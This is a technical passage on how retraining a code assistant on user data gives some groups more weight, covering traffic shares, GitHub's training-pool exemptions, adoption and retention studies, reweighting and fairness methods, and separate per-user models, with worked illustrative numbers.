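Every formula in the previous sections contains the traffic share w, and most of the examples simply gave novices and experts equal shares. Real shares depend on how much each person uses the assistant, whether the company may train on her data, and whether she keeps using the tool. These differences can easily outweigh the measured differences in acceptance. (Novices and experts are still invented groups, and the worked numbers are illustrations calculated for this text.)

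### How much each person uses the assistant

Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and a novice sees 100 suggestions a day while an expert sees 300. Dohmke and colleagues found that the least active Copilot users accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active accepted 26.2%. If novices and experts accept at those rates, a novice accepts about 32 suggestions a day and an expert about 79, so experts supply 71% of the accepted suggestions. An expert would need to see only 22% more suggestions than a novice to accept as many.

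A 3-to-1 difference in traffic matters under the other training rules too. If the company trains on all text, the running example with pulls of 0.8 and 0.2 settles at 0.92 instead of 0.8. If it trains on suggestions that users accept unchanged, the extra traffic can reverse the outcome. In the earlier case, novices accepted X 60% of the time and Y 10%, experts accepted X 5% and Y 30%, and X won with equal traffic. When experts supply three-quarters of the traffic, average acceptance is 25% for Y and about 19% for X, so Y wins. If acceptance is the reward, experts' 75% share exceeds the 60% threshold from the earlier example in which both groups had the same threshold for accepting suggestions, and above that share their rejections kept a suggestion from everyone.

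Few public figures show how unevenly people use assistants. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, quote a Fortune report that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) in 30 days. The heaviest user accounted for 281 billion, or just under 0.5% of the total. If 50,000 people used the tools, which is a guess, this person used over 200 times the average.

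Token counts are a poor measure of how much a user adds to an acceptance log, because an agent can use enormous numbers of tokens rereading files without showing the user anything to accept. But a few heavy users can matter a lot even if they are less extreme than their token counts suggest. If 10 of 1,000 users each produced 50 times as much data as each of the others, those 10 would produce about a third of the data in the log, unless the company capped each user's data.

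### Who is in GitHub's training pool

A user whose data the company doesn't train on has no weight in the log, whatever her pull or selectivity. GitHub's current policy excludes many professional programmers in this way. GitHub trains on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users who haven't opted out, but its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts accounts that an organization provides, such as Copilot Business and Enterprise. GitHub also excludes activity in enterprise-owned repositories. Students and teachers with free Pro plans are exempt too, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*.

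Some professionals did contribute before the policy took effect in April 2026. In the preceding year, GitHub had begun training on Microsoft employees' data, which it credits with higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It planned to add its own employees' data next.

Organizations can keep code out of the training data even when people use personal accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows personal plans for university code only if the user has disabled training and obtained written approval. heise reports complaints that users can opt out only for a whole account, not for a single repository. A freelancer with one confidential project would therefore have to withdraw her hobby projects too.

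These rules could raise or lower the experts' share of the pool. Suppose experts generate 75% of all Copilot traffic, and the exemption for organizations removes 80% of the experts' traffic but only 40% of the novices'. The two groups then have equal shares of the pool. But if many novices are students, and the student exemption raises the novices' loss to 80% as well, the experts' share returns to 75%. Opt-outs could then lower it, since experienced developers may be more likely to find the setting or to have code they want to protect. GitHub has published no breakdown of the pool by experience, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest to the truth.

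The exemptions may also remove many of the users with the lowest pull, because employers' style guides and code reviews limit how much people change the way they write. If the remaining users all had the same high pull, an assistant trained on all text would settle more slowly, but their weights would still equal their traffic shares.

People outside the pool may still receive the resulting model. GitHub tells users that taking part will improve performance for everyone. An engineer with an Enterprise account could get an assistant that has learned from hobbyists and freelancers but not from her. If the live tests GitHub uses to choose between candidate models include her plan, she might still have some influence.

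### Who tries an agent and who stays

In the company trials of Copilot's autocomplete, junior developers were more likely than senior ones to try the tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the opposite for Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, when they followed Microsoft software engineers from January to April 2026. In any given week, engineers at the two most junior levels had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying the agent for the first time than mid-level engineers. Engineers one level above the middle had about 22% higher odds.

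These differences are modest. If 5% of the mid-level engineers who hadn't yet tried the tool did so each week, 56% of mid-level engineers would have tried it after 16 weeks, compared with about 51% of the most junior engineers. The estimates compare engineers with similar tenure, coding activity, earlier Copilot use and exposure to colleagues who used the tool, so the raw gap between junior and senior engineers could be larger or smaller.

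Colleagues' use was a much stronger predictor of trying the tool than seniority was. When more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as when none had. The study can't distinguish the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to work together. Either way, whole teams may enter the log at about the same time and bring their shared conventions with them.

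Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as staying if they used the tool on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Seniority had no consistent relation to staying, but earlier coding activity did. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying the tool than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of staying once they had tried it. So the engineers who already write the most code are also more likely to enter the log and remain in it. Junior engineers who adopted an agent increased their merged pull requests by more than mid-level engineers did, which may partly offset this skew.

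Two weeks is a short time to test retention, and the adoption sample excluded engineers who had used Copilot CLI before January or had access to Claude Code, a rival agent. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells the tool.

### When badly served users leave

People may leave because the assistant doesn't suit them, and then w depends on the model. A shared model tends to suit small groups less well even before anyone leaves. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one model and two groups. If 90% of users want the model to be at 0 and 10% want it at 1, the average squared error is lowest at 0.1. The error is then 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. The average is 0.09, so a company that looked only at the average would hardly notice the minority's problem.

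Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, add departures to repeated retraining. If N_g is the number of users in group g, then

N_g in the next round = N_g × ν(R_g(θ)) + c_g

where R_g(θ) is the group's average loss under the current model, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and c_g is the number of new users. The higher the loss, the fewer stay.

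In one simulation, two groups start with the same number of users, get the same number of newcomers, and use a classifier that is accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy cause slightly more users to leave one group. The next classifier then fits the other group a little better, so even more users leave the shrinking group. After 500 rounds, that group contributes almost no data.

The same can happen to a code assistant. Suppose novices always write loops (0), experts always write one-liners (1), suggestions don't change anyone's style, and everyone produces the same amount of code. The model suggests one-liners as often as they occur in the log. After each round, the fraction of a group that stays is 0.95 − 0.6 × (the distance between the group's style and the model's fraction of one-liners)². New novices and new experts then arrive, each group equal to 10% of the initial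 user base. If experts start with 55% of users, they have 62% after 10 rounds and 74% after 20, and their share settles at 91%. The model's share of one-liners also rises from 55% to 91%, even though half of all newcomers prefer loops.

A user can also drop out of the log for only some tasks. Dean and colleagues point out that a group in their model can stand for a type of task instead of a type of person. An expert might keep the assistant on for routine tests and switch it off for unusual code, where it serves her badly. She would still count as a user, but the company would lose the data that differ most from what the model already suggests.

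### When a small tilt stays small

Departures don't always have this effect. In the example, 5% of users leave each round even when the model suits them perfectly. If that figure were 20%, with everything else the same, the experts' initial advantage would fade and each group would end up with half of the users. When people often leave for reasons unrelated to the model, newcomers make up more of the user base, and the advantage has less time to build up.

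Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition that covers both cases. For two groups with equal numbers and equal losses, the balance is unstable if

ρ > 2(1 − ν)/|ν′|

Here, at the balance point, ν is the fraction of users who stay and |ν′| is how quickly that fraction falls as the loss rises. ρ measures how strongly a small change in the groups' shares lowers one group's loss and raises the other's. In the example, ρ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.67 when 5% of well-served users leave and 1.17 when 20% do, so only the first balance is unstable. If the model can use the surrounding code to give each group what it wants, the groups don't conflict and ρ is 0.

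High turnover doesn't stabilize the balance between the groups if the assistant always suggests the more common form, because even the smallest majority then gets exactly the form it prefers. In the example, whichever group starts with a slight majority ends up with 93% of users when 5% of well-served users leave per round, and with 80% when 20% leave. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no retention function can make the balance stable for a model that estimates a median, which also jumps to the majority's position.

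Pull also affects departures. Suppose novices and experts again have pulls of 0.8 and 0.2, equal traffic, and the original retention rule. At the stable point of 0.8, each group's final code is 0.16 away from the model. If users judge the assistant by how much they have to change its suggestions, both groups leave at the same rate, and a small advantage for either one shrinks by about 3.5% per round. But if they compare the suggestions with the code they would have written on their own, novices are much less satisfied, because their own code is 0.8 away from the model and experts' code is only 0.2 away. Experts then end up with 93% of the traffic, and the model settles at 0.98.

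Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, show that a difference in retention can keep growing if a larger share of users brings a group better service. Once a group's share starts to rise, it continues to rise until it settles. If the rules and users' preferences stay fixed, the ratio of the two groups approaches

N₁/N₂ = (c₁/c₂) × (1 − ν₂)/(1 − ν₁)

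If two groups gain the same number of newcomers each round, a group that loses 5% of its users per round will end up four times as large as one that loses 20%. A steady supply of newcomers therefore keeps the smaller group's share of users from falling to zero, unless the larger group stops losing users.

If people leave because of loss, giving both groups the same loss keeps their shares in line with the numbers of newcomers. Equalizing something else may not help. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, rules that gave both groups the same decision threshold or the same rate of favorable decisions left one group dominant, even in some cases where the other had more newcomers. Jin, Liu and colleagues warn in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) that common fairness methods can fail and disrupt the loop's stability when the data change in response to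 the model.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their ideas on people using autocomplete. They trained simple next-word models on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. Each of 1,000 crowd workers used one of the models to help copy ten tweets in one of the dialects, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the autocomplete. The researchers used the answers to simulate repeated retraining. With ordinary training, retention among the minority-dialect group was about 70%. A training method that protects badly served users raised it to 85%, with only a slight loss for the majority.

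The workers' comments suggested that they cared more about completions of slang than of common words, so prediction error was only a rough measure of what would make them leave. However, they were copying assigned tweets rather than writing their own, and their statements about whether they would stop using the tool may not match what they would do. For code, Murphy-Hill and colleagues recorded who actually stayed, but not how well the agent's code matched each engineer's style, so their data can't show whether a poor match led anyone to stop using the agent.

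## Reweighting users in a shared model

A company that doesn't like where its assistant is settling can keep one shared model and change how much each user's data count in training. A weight that corrects for differences in volume, acceptance or pull leaves the other two in place, and it can even hurt the group that the company wanted to help. (The worked numbers are again illustrations calculated for this text.)

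### Caps on volume

The simplest correction is to limit how much data any one user contributes. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, describe a method that does this for models like those in phone keyboards, which predict the next word. It first calculates a separate update to the shared model from each user's text and then averages the updates. User k gets the weight

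w_k = min(n_k/ŵ, 1)

where n_k is her number of training examples and ŵ is the cap. With a cap of 500, a user with 5,000 examples counts as much as a user with 500, and ten times as much as a user with 50. The method also clips the updates, which means that it shrinks any update larger than a chosen size S to that size.

McMahan and colleagues clipped each user's update to protect privacy. They also added random noise, aiming to make it practically impossible to tell from the finished model whether it had learned from a particular person's text. On data from 763,430 users, the model with clipping and noise predicted 17.49% of words correctly, compared with 17.62% for an ordinary model, but it needed far more computation. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether people who type little got better predictions. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*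 (2019) clips each user's update in the same way.

A cap would mostly affect the heaviest users. In the earlier example, 10 heavy users out of 1,000 supplied a third of the log. A cap at twice the ordinary amount reduces their share to 2%. When experts produced three times as much text as novices, the running example settled at 0.92, and a cap that equalizes their output brings it back to 0.8. The cap doesn't lower it further because experts still keep four times as much of their own practice as novices do. A cap on each user also doesn't limit the influence a group gets from having more members.

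Tight clipping can also let a small majority of users get most of what it wants, because it comes close to counting how many users are on each side of the model. McMahan and colleagues note that clipping introduces bias and that S should ideally be larger than nearly all updates. Suppose a user's update is the gap between her text and the model. In the first round of the running example, novices are 0.1 below the model and experts 0.4 above it. If S is 0.1, the two groups' updates cancel out and the model stays at 0.5, which looks like a perfect correction. But if experts made up 51% of users, the model would eventually settle at 0.88, compared with 0.81 without clipping.

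### Weights for acceptance and for pull

When a company trains on accepted suggestions that users have edited, it can remove the extra influence of users who accept more often by dividing the weight of each group's data by that group's acceptance rate. At GitHub's acceptance rates, this moves the stable point from 0.77 back to 0.8, not to 0.5.

This correction reduces the novices' weight from 23% to 20%. Before it, their higher acceptance rate partly made up for their stronger pull. In the extreme case where each group's acceptance rate equals its pull, the higher rate made up for the stronger pull completely, and the correction moves the stable point from 0.5 to 0.8.

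To remove the effect of pull when training on all text, the company has to multiply each group's data by 1/(1 − s_g), which cancels the 1 − s_g in the group's weight at the stable point. Novices get a factor of 5 and experts get 1.25. The novices' text then makes up 80% of the weighted data, and each retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = 0.8 × 0.8θₜ + 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2θₜ) = 0.16 + 0.68θₜ

With this reweighting, the model settles at 0.5, so each group's own practice counts equally. But most of the weight goes to text that largely repeats the model's own suggestions, which slows convergence: each round leaves 68% of the remaining gap instead of 50%. A company that started at 0.8 would need six rounds to close nine-tenths of the gap, instead of four.

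The factors grow rapidly as pull approaches 1, reaching 20 at a pull of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. At a pull of 1, the log contains no information about the user's own practice. Small errors in estimating pull also matter. If the novices' actual pull was 0.8 but the company estimated it at 0.7, the model would settle at 0.6. If the company estimated it at 0.9, the model would settle at 0.33.

The company also has to know whether suggestions replace what users would have written or add to it. If users add suggested comments to their own, the same factors would give the novices' practice four times the weight of the experts'. In general, the right factor is 1/(1 − r_g), where r_g is the fraction of a group's own practice that suggestions replace.

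A company that withholds suggestions at random to estimate pull already has a direct sample of each group's own practice. If it trained only on that sample, the model would reach 0.5 in a single round without any estimate of pull. If it instead mixed the sample into the ordinary log, with suggestions withheld in 5% of places, the stable point would fall only from 0.8 to 0.77. Training on the sample alone means much less data, and some users go without suggestions. The sample also shows only what people write without help today, and the assistant may already have changed their habits.

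### Acceptance weights that follow the model

When users leave accepted suggestions unchanged, dividing by the acceptance rate does much more. Let π(y) be suggestion y's share of the model's output and A_g(y) the probability that group g accepts it. The group's current acceptance rate is then ā_g = Σ π(y)A_g(y), and dividing its data by that rate gives

π_next(y) = π(y) Σ w_g A_g(y)/ā_g

This update has the same form as the one Falahati and colleagues derived for users who choose among very many candidates. The acceptance probability replaces e^r, and the current acceptance rate replaces its average, Z. An editor that shows one suggestion at a time can therefore have the same effect as one that shows a long list, and that effect helps a minority's favorite survive.

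In the earlier case where both groups preferred their favorite by 6 to 1, X took over because novices accepted twice as often as experts. If the company recalculates the weights in every round, X and Y each settle at half. As X spreads, experts accept less, so each of their remaining acceptances counts for more, and most of those are for Y.

The weights have to keep changing for this to work. Suppose the company introduces them when X already makes up 80% of suggestions. Novices then accept 50% of what they see and experts 10%, so an expert's acceptance counts five times as much as a novice's. The table shows X's share from then on.

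| Retrainings | Weights recalculated every round | Weights fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 55% | 37% |
| 4 | 52% | 24% |

With fixed weights, Y takes over instead of X. Fixed weights avoid a takeover only if the company sets them when X and Y are equally common. Even then, they don't push the shares in either direction, so nothing corrects a chance shift.

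Recalculated weights correct for differences in how often groups accept suggestions, but not for differences in how selective they are. In the case where novices had 60% of the traffic and were almost indifferent between X and Y, X still disappears. The weights also have no effect on a suggestion that the model never shows. They make the log noisier too. A group that accepts 1% of suggestions gets a factor of 100, so a few accidental presses of Tab can matter.

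The result is different again if acceptance is the reward. In the earlier example, a model that couldn't distinguish the groups showed everyone a suggestion that experts mostly rejected. Dividing each group's rewards by its acceptance rate gives more weight to the experts' negative average reward, so the model shows the suggestion to nobody. Reweighting can change which group's preference the model follows here, but only a model that distinguishes the groups can satisfy both.

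### Fairness methods for models that change their data

Fairness researchers usually start from the model's loss on each group instead of from acceptance or pull. One approach, distributionally robust optimization (or worst-case training), considers every reweighting of the data within some limit and chooses the model that does best under the least favorable one. This gives more weight to data that the model predicts badly, and it doesn't require labeling users by group. Hashimoto and colleagues used this approach to keep users of a minority dialect from leaving.

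Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that repeated worst-case training converges if its objective is smooth and curves upward everywhere and

ωε < γ/β

This is the usual condition for retraining to converge, apart from the factor ω, which limits how strongly the worst-case data can shift relative to the real data.

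They tested the method on artificial data, 80% from group A and 20% from group B, in which people changed their features in response to the classifier. A straight line could separate the two classes within either group, but no single line worked for both. After 30 rounds, with the strongest reaction in the comparison (ε = 0.5), accuracy was as follows:

| | Ordinary retraining | Worst-case training |
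|---|---|---|
| Group A | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| Group B | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Everyone | 83.8% | 72.5% |

The minority gained 12 points and the majority lost 16. With the weakest reaction, the majority lost 21 points and overall accuracy fell by 15. In a second test, on credit data, worst-case training converged about as readily as ordinary retraining, and neither converged when people reacted very strongly.

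The majority's loss is large partly because the simple classifier could serve one group only at the expense of the other. A large code model that can infer a programmer's style from the surrounding code may avoid this trade-off.

In their paper on polarization, Jin and colleagues object that the conditions of this proof are strict and hard to verify. They give an example in which two groups have the fixed values 1 and −1, and each group's share of users grows as the model moves toward that group's value. In each round, the developer gives extra weight to the group that the last model served worse, and the model alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

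The example is weaker evidence against worst-case training than they suggest, because the oscillation comes from using the previous model to choose the weights. Worst-case training as they define it chooses the model and the weights together. Here it would pick 0, where both groups have the same loss, and stay there. But a company that calculates weights from last month's log could easily overcorrect as in the example.

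Adding a penalty for differences between the groups' losses can also cause trouble. Jin and colleagues show that such a penalty can make the objective curve downward in places, which removes the guarantee that retraining converges. In their simulation, the model kept moving. They propose penalizing squared losses instead, either of groups or of individual samples, or using group weights of the form

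q_g ∝ p_g(1 + ρL_g)

where p_g is the group's share of the data, L_g is its loss in the previous round, and ρ sets the strength of the correction. These weights also depend on the previous round, but they rise gradually with the loss. Jin and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if users react weakly enough, and the limit on their reactions becomes tighter as ρ increases.

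Their experiments compared these methods with ordinary retraining in settings where badly served users leave. In a simulation with 10,000 samples from two groups, all three methods reduced the difference in loss between the groups and kept them closer in size, and the group weights seemed to work best. On credit data, where people also changed their features, the penalty on individual samples seemed to work best. A third test used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a small neural network, a setup that violates the conditions of the proof. The methods still reduced unfairness, but at the highest strength two of them, including the group weights, became unstable.

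None of these methods would correct the imbalance in the running example. At the stable point of 0.8, the two groups have the same loss, so neither looks disadvantaged. The novices' loss is low because they have already adopted much of what the model suggests.

The methods do respond to differences in traffic. If experts supply three-quarters of the text, worst-case training with a wide enough limit lowers the stable point from 0.92 back to 0.8, as a cap would. Jin and colleagues' weights lower it only to 0.91 with ρ = 5, the largest value in their credit experiment, because the losses in this example are small. To detect the effect of pull, a company would have to measure loss on code that users wrote without suggestions, where the model fits novices much worse than experts.

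### Importance weights in large neural networks

All the calculations above assume that doubling an example's weight has the same effect as including it twice, and that fitting some examples better means fitting others worse. Large neural networks can often fit every training example, and then the second assumption may not hold.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights made a large difference early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the fraction of images that a network labeled as dogs no longer depended clearly on them. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values.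 The effect of weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

They had expected this from theory about simpler networks. Once a network classifies all the training examples correctly, further training mainly pushes the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Where that boundary ends up depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes the effect formally.

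Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same on CIFAR-10. But as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out, how much of the effect returns then depends on settings unrelated to the weights. A company that gave novices four times the weight therefore couldn't rely on their having four times the influence on the model.

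Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights lose their effect in large networks because of the standard cross-entropy loss, not the size of the network. This loss's penalty for examples the network already classifies correctly shrinks exponentially. With losses that shrink more slowly, weights keep their effect even in very large networks.

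The problem is probably milder for code completion than for classifying cats and dogs. One programmer may write a loop where another writes a one-liner in practically the same place, so no model can predict both with certainty. It has to give each form a probability, which depends on the users' weights. Language models are also usually trained on each example only a few times, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights matter early in training. But if a company makes many passes over a small log when fine-tuning a large model, the model may memorize which form followed which surrounding code. The weights could then lose much of their effect, and the company would notice only if it compared the new model's suggestions with what the weights should have produced.

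### Equal say or better code

Whether a company should want any of these corrections depends on what the assistant is for. The aim could be to count every user's practice equally, or it could be to write the best code possible, in which case it may be good that experts have 80% of the weight. Novices may even agree with giving experts more weight. Someone who writes loops because she has never seen the alternative doesn't necessarily prefer them, and she may use the assistant partly to learn what experienced programmers do.

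The weak point in this argument is that training on all text rewards resistance to suggestions, whether or not it comes from skill. A programmer can have a pull near zero because she knows better, because her employer enforces a style guide, or because she writes outdated error handling out of habit. Without measurements of pull, nobody can tell how often the most resistant users are also the best. A company that wants quality would do better to select code that passes tests and review, whoever wrote it, than to rely on users' resistance.

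That works for correctness and security, which often have a right answer. It doesn't help with naming styles or the choice between a loop and a one-liner, where both versions pass every test. For these, equal influence is easier to defend, though expert style still disadvantages novices if they can't read the code they accept.

In Falahati and colleagues' model, the weight of each preference can represent either the size of a user group or a policy choice about how much influence that group should have. In the running example, multiplying the novices' data by 4 relative to the experts' gives each group half the weight, and multiplying it by 1.7 gives the novices 30%.

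A little evidence suggests that a model can reflect several preferences without losing quality. Falahati and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10 using a standard measure of image quality, on which lower scores are better. The score fell from 100.0 with one preference to 77.6 with two equally weighted ones and 35.9 with five. However, this measure compares the generated images with the full range of real ones, so a generator that produces almost only one class scores badly even if each picture is good. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a mixture of coding styles would contain more bugs.

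### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, seem to show that some of these aims are out of reach. They model an owner and a public who take turns filtering a model's output. The owner selects outputs, the model learns from the selection, and the public then decides which of the new outputs to keep and share. The theorem says that if the two sides have different favorites, no recursive process of this kind can satisfy all of these conditions:

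- Outputs that only one side favors never shrink toward a zero share.
- Swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the final result unchanged.
- The final result doesn't depend on what the model produced at the start.

*The Alignment Game* presents this as a choice of which condition to give up, but its other theorems imply that the first condition fails even if either of the others is given up. If the owner and the public share some favorites, only those survive. If they share none, only the owner's favorites that the public likes best survive. In both cases, anything that only the public favors disappears.

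The theorem also doesn't carry over to users who filter the output in parallel rather than in sequence. In the example with equal traffic and recalculated acceptance weights, X and Y each keep half of the suggestions. The result is the same from any starting model that includes both, and swapping the groups' preferences doesn't change it, so all of the conditions hold. This agrees with the same four researchers' earlier proof that competing favorites can coexist. The starting model still matters if there are several equally popular ways to write X, because their relative shares stay as they were in that model.

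The theorem also does not apply to training on everything users write. It assumes that the model's own filtered output eventually makes up practically all of the data, but anchored users add some of their own practice in every round.

It is more relevant to the relationship between a company and its users. Developers of code assistants filter training data and use automatic graders, so they are in the owner's position. Suppose a grader scores one-liners higher and removes most loops before each retraining. Giving novices more weight then increases their influence only over the code that the grader keeps. A company could therefore weight its users equally and still determine most of the result.

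## A separate model for each user

A company can also stop sharing the model and retrain a separate one for each user on her own data. In the anchored model, each user's assistant then settles at her own practice, and nobody else's behavior affects where that is. But the most easily influenced users get there slowest and with the noisiest models, and a user without firm habits may simply keep those of the model she started with. (The novices and experts are still invented, and the worked numbers are illustrations calculated for this text.)

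### Where each model settles

A separate model behaves like the single-user model in the function-length example. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the user's own practice b by her pull s, so the model settles at b for any pull below 1. In the running example, where the shared model settled at 0.8, separate models settle at 0 (only loops) for novices and at 1 (only one-liners) for experts. The company doesn't need to estimate anyone's pull, as it would to correct for pull with weights in a shared model. The stable point is also the performative optimum, because the model's error at b is zero.

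If users add suggestions to what they already write, a separate model exaggerates each user's own practice. Someone who writes 0.2 comments per function herself and keeps 80% of the suggested ones ends up with a model that suggests 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 comment per function. Still, no other user's comments contribute to that rate.

If the company trains each user's model on the suggestions that user accepts unchanged, the model settles on the user's favorite. In the earlier case, where novices accepted X 50% of the time and Y 45%, the experts' stronger preference made the shared model settle on Y for everyone. With separate models, the novices' models settle on X, but its share takes 21 rounds to rise from 50% to 90% because novices only slightly prefer it. The experts' models pass 90% for Y in two rounds.

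Giving each user a separate model, like reweighting, leaves open whether the company should preserve novices' habits. It also makes a careless user easy to exploit if acceptance is the reward, since the model no longer has to infer which user it is serving.

### Slow and noisy for the most influenced

A higher pull slows the model down, because more of the log is the model's own output. It also makes the model noisier, because a round's log is only a sample of what the user writes. If sampling error adds variance σ² in each round, and a fraction s² of the existing variance carries over, the long-run variance V satisfies V = s²V + σ², so

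V = σ²/(1 − s²)

For example, if a user's functions average 10 lines with a standard deviation of 8, and she writes 64 functions between retrainings, the average length of those 64 will typically differ from 10 lines by about 8/√64 = 1 line.

| Pull | Rounds to halve the distance from b | Long-run variance, relative to one round | Typical long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Less than 1 | 1.04 | 1.0 line |
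| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.7 lines |
| 0.98 | 34 | 25 | 5.0 lines |

With monthly retraining, the user with a pull of 0.98 would wait almost three years for her model to get halfway to her own practice. Even then, it could easily suggest functions of 5 or 15 lines when she would write 10, and once it had drifted from her practice, it would take years to return. In a shared model, the sampling errors of thousands of users mostly cancel out.

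Training on everything the user has written so far, instead of only the latest round, reduces noise. At a pull of 0.98, it keeps the variance below 1.7 times that of a single round. But it also slows convergence, because the early text that the first models shaped stays in the training data. At a pull of 0.8, halving the distance to the point where the model settles takes 15 rounds instead of 3, and at 0.98 it would take hundreds of trillions.

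Withholding suggestions at random works better. In the shared model, withholding them in 5% of places hardly moved the stable point. With a separate model, withholding the same share reduces an effective pull of 0.98 to 0.93 (0.95 × 0.98). Halving the distance then takes 10 rounds instead of 34, and the long-run variance falls from 25 times that of a single round to 7.5 times. The users who benefit most are those who rely on suggestions most, so they may also be the most annoyed when suggestions don't appear.

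### Models that are partly shared

Companies would probably adapt a shared model to each user rather than build every model from nothing, so other users' habits would again influence each model. Suppose each new model is a mixture, half learned from its user's latest text and half copied from the average of all users' current models. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the novices' models settle at 0.61, still far from novices' own practice at 0, and the experts' models settle at 0.85, fairly close to experts' own practice at 1.

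| Share of each model learned from its own user | Novices' models | Experts' models |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Even a small shared part has a large effect on novices' models. When 90% of a novice's training mix is her own text, only a fifth of that text reflects her own practice, and the rest repeats what the model suggested. Each round's mix is therefore 18% her own practice, 72% repeated suggestions and 10% the average model. In the long run, the average model gets 10/28, or 36%, of the weight, even though it supplies only 10% of the mix.

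In return, sharing reduces the noise. If there are enough users for the average model to be nearly free of noise, a half-shared model with a pull of 0.98 cuts the long-run variance from 25 times the variance of a single round to a third of a single round's variance. A user who writes little might well prefer this steadier model, even if it is somewhat wrong, to one that is right on average but erratic.

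Training on users' own machines doesn't give them separate models either if a server then combines the results into one global model, as in the method by Zheng and colleagues.

### When the user's preferences follow the model

Separation works in the anchored model because users always have their own practice to return to. Suppose instead that a user's own practice moves a tenth of the way toward her latest text each round, as in the earlier variation. If a novice's separate model starts from the shared model at 0.8, her practice and her model meet at 0.23 instead of 0. Other users no longer contribute data, but they still affect where her model settles because they influenced the shared model it started from.

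Wei and colleagues study a loop in which preferences drift toward the model's output and have no fixed anchor. They describe the loop's single preference as the aggregate of a whole population, but a private loop also consists of one preference and one model. They note that the same equation describes, on average, an individual whose preference moves toward whichever output she sees.

In their model, each output x has a list of features φ(x), and the user's preference w is a list of the same kind. The better the two match, the higher the reward r(x). The user chooses as in the model by Ferbach and colleagues, except that the exponent becomes τr(x), where the constant τ sets how sharply she distinguishes between outputs. After each retraining, her preference becomes

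wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + β × (average features of the new model's output)

where β is how quickly she adapts. A fraction η of the training data comes from her choices and the rest from a fixed outside source.

If all the data come from the user's choices (η = 1), any single output can be a stable point, where the model produces only that output and the user prefers it to all others. The lead an output needs for the loop to provably lock onto it depends on γ, the smallest margin by which a user fully devoted to that output would reward it above any other. The proof requires the user's initial preference to lie within γ/4 of the output's features and, when there are many candidates and choices are sharp, the output's initial share to exceed 1 − γ/8. Two further limits matter when there are few candidates or choices are less sharp. If the outputs have no features in common, γ is 1 and the initial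 share must exceed 87.5%. So the theorem guarantees that a dominant output stays dominant, but it doesn't show that a small lead is enough.

In the experiments, far smaller initial shares were enough, as with the image generator that came to produce mostly planes. A second type of image generator produced 58% to 59% planes after ten rounds in each of three runs. GPT-2, retrained on news texts in four categories, produced more than 90% sports news after ten rounds when the simulated user initially preferred sports, and it converged similarly on science and technology when she preferred that.

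In the image experiments, lock-in was slower when the user adapted more quickly. With β = 0.3 instead of 0.01, her preference first moved toward the model's varied output and became weaker, so her choices steered the model less. Her preference for planes recovered only as they became more common. But these simulated users all started with a strong preference for one class, so the experiments don't show what happens with users who have little preference.

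A two-form example shows how much the starting model can matter to such a user. When novices accepted each form at 0.9 times its current share, X had to start above 61% to win in the shared model, because experts preferred Y. A novice's separate model isn't trained on expert data, so whichever form starts above 50% takes over. A form that starts at 51% passes 90% within six rounds. A tiny majority in the old shared model therefore determines which form the novice gets, even though the company has removed everyone else's data.

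### How much outside data prevents lock-in

Outside data can remove this dependence on the starting point. The condition under which Wei and colleagues prove this is

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

L_p limits how strongly a change in the model affects the chosen data, and L_w does the same for a change in preference. The condition is very strict. The experiments use τ = 5, but even at τ = 1, where the best possible match is only about seven times as likely to be chosen as the worst, the condition requires that her choices make up at most 0.28% of the training data.

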